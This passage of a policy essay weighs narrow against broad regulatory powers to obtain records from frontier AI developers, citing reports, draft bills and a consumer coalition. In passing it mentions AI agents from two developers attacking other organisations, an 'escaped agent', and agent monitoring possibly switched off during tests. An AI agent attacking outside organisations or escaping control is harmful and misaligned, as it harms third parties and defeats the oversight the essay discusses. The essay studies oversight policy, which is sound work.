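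An agency may also be unable to use what it gets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to share this concern, because the bill calls for a yearly report on whether there are enough qualified verifiers. Without enough of them, a legal right of access may lead to confident reports by people who do not understand what they have read.

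Developers have an interest in keeping regulators' powers narrow. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its arguments closely, but the risks of leaks and political abuse are real.

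### The case for broad powers

A narrow law works only if legislators correctly predict what will go wrong. In 2025, California's legislators chose to count a loss of control as an incident only if it killed or injured someone. Within a year, AI agents from two leading developers had attacked other organisations, apparently without injuring anybody. Legislators can amend the definition, but the next incident may fall outside the new one. An official with a general power to ask questions could ask about it without waiting for an amendment.

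Published frameworks cannot fill the gap by themselves either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish them. They are useful to a regulator as promises it can check. But without access to the underlying records, an official who reads that a company monitors its agents cannot tell whether the monitoring was switched off for important tests.

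In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to mandate standards and independent audits. Writing on the coalition's behalf, ARI (2026) said the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Events in 2026 support this, since even OpenAI and Anthropic, which were among the more cooperative developers, placed limits on outside evaluators.

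Supporters of broad powers can answer much of the objection about cost by proposing narrowly drafted demands, and much of the objection about leaks by proposing that regulators examine records on the company's premises. Regulators' lack of expertise is harder to fix quickly, but it partly results from narrow laws, since an agency that receives only short summaries has little reason to hire people who can read a transcript.

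Political abuse remains the most serious objection, but it applies more to the power to block a release than to the power to demand records. An official who blocks a release can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars before a judge hears the case. A demand for an escaped agent's logs may be unwelcome and expensive, but the company can keep selling its products while it contests the demand. American lawmakers have so far done more to write emergency powers to stop a model than to give officials a direct way to obtain the evidence that would justify using them.
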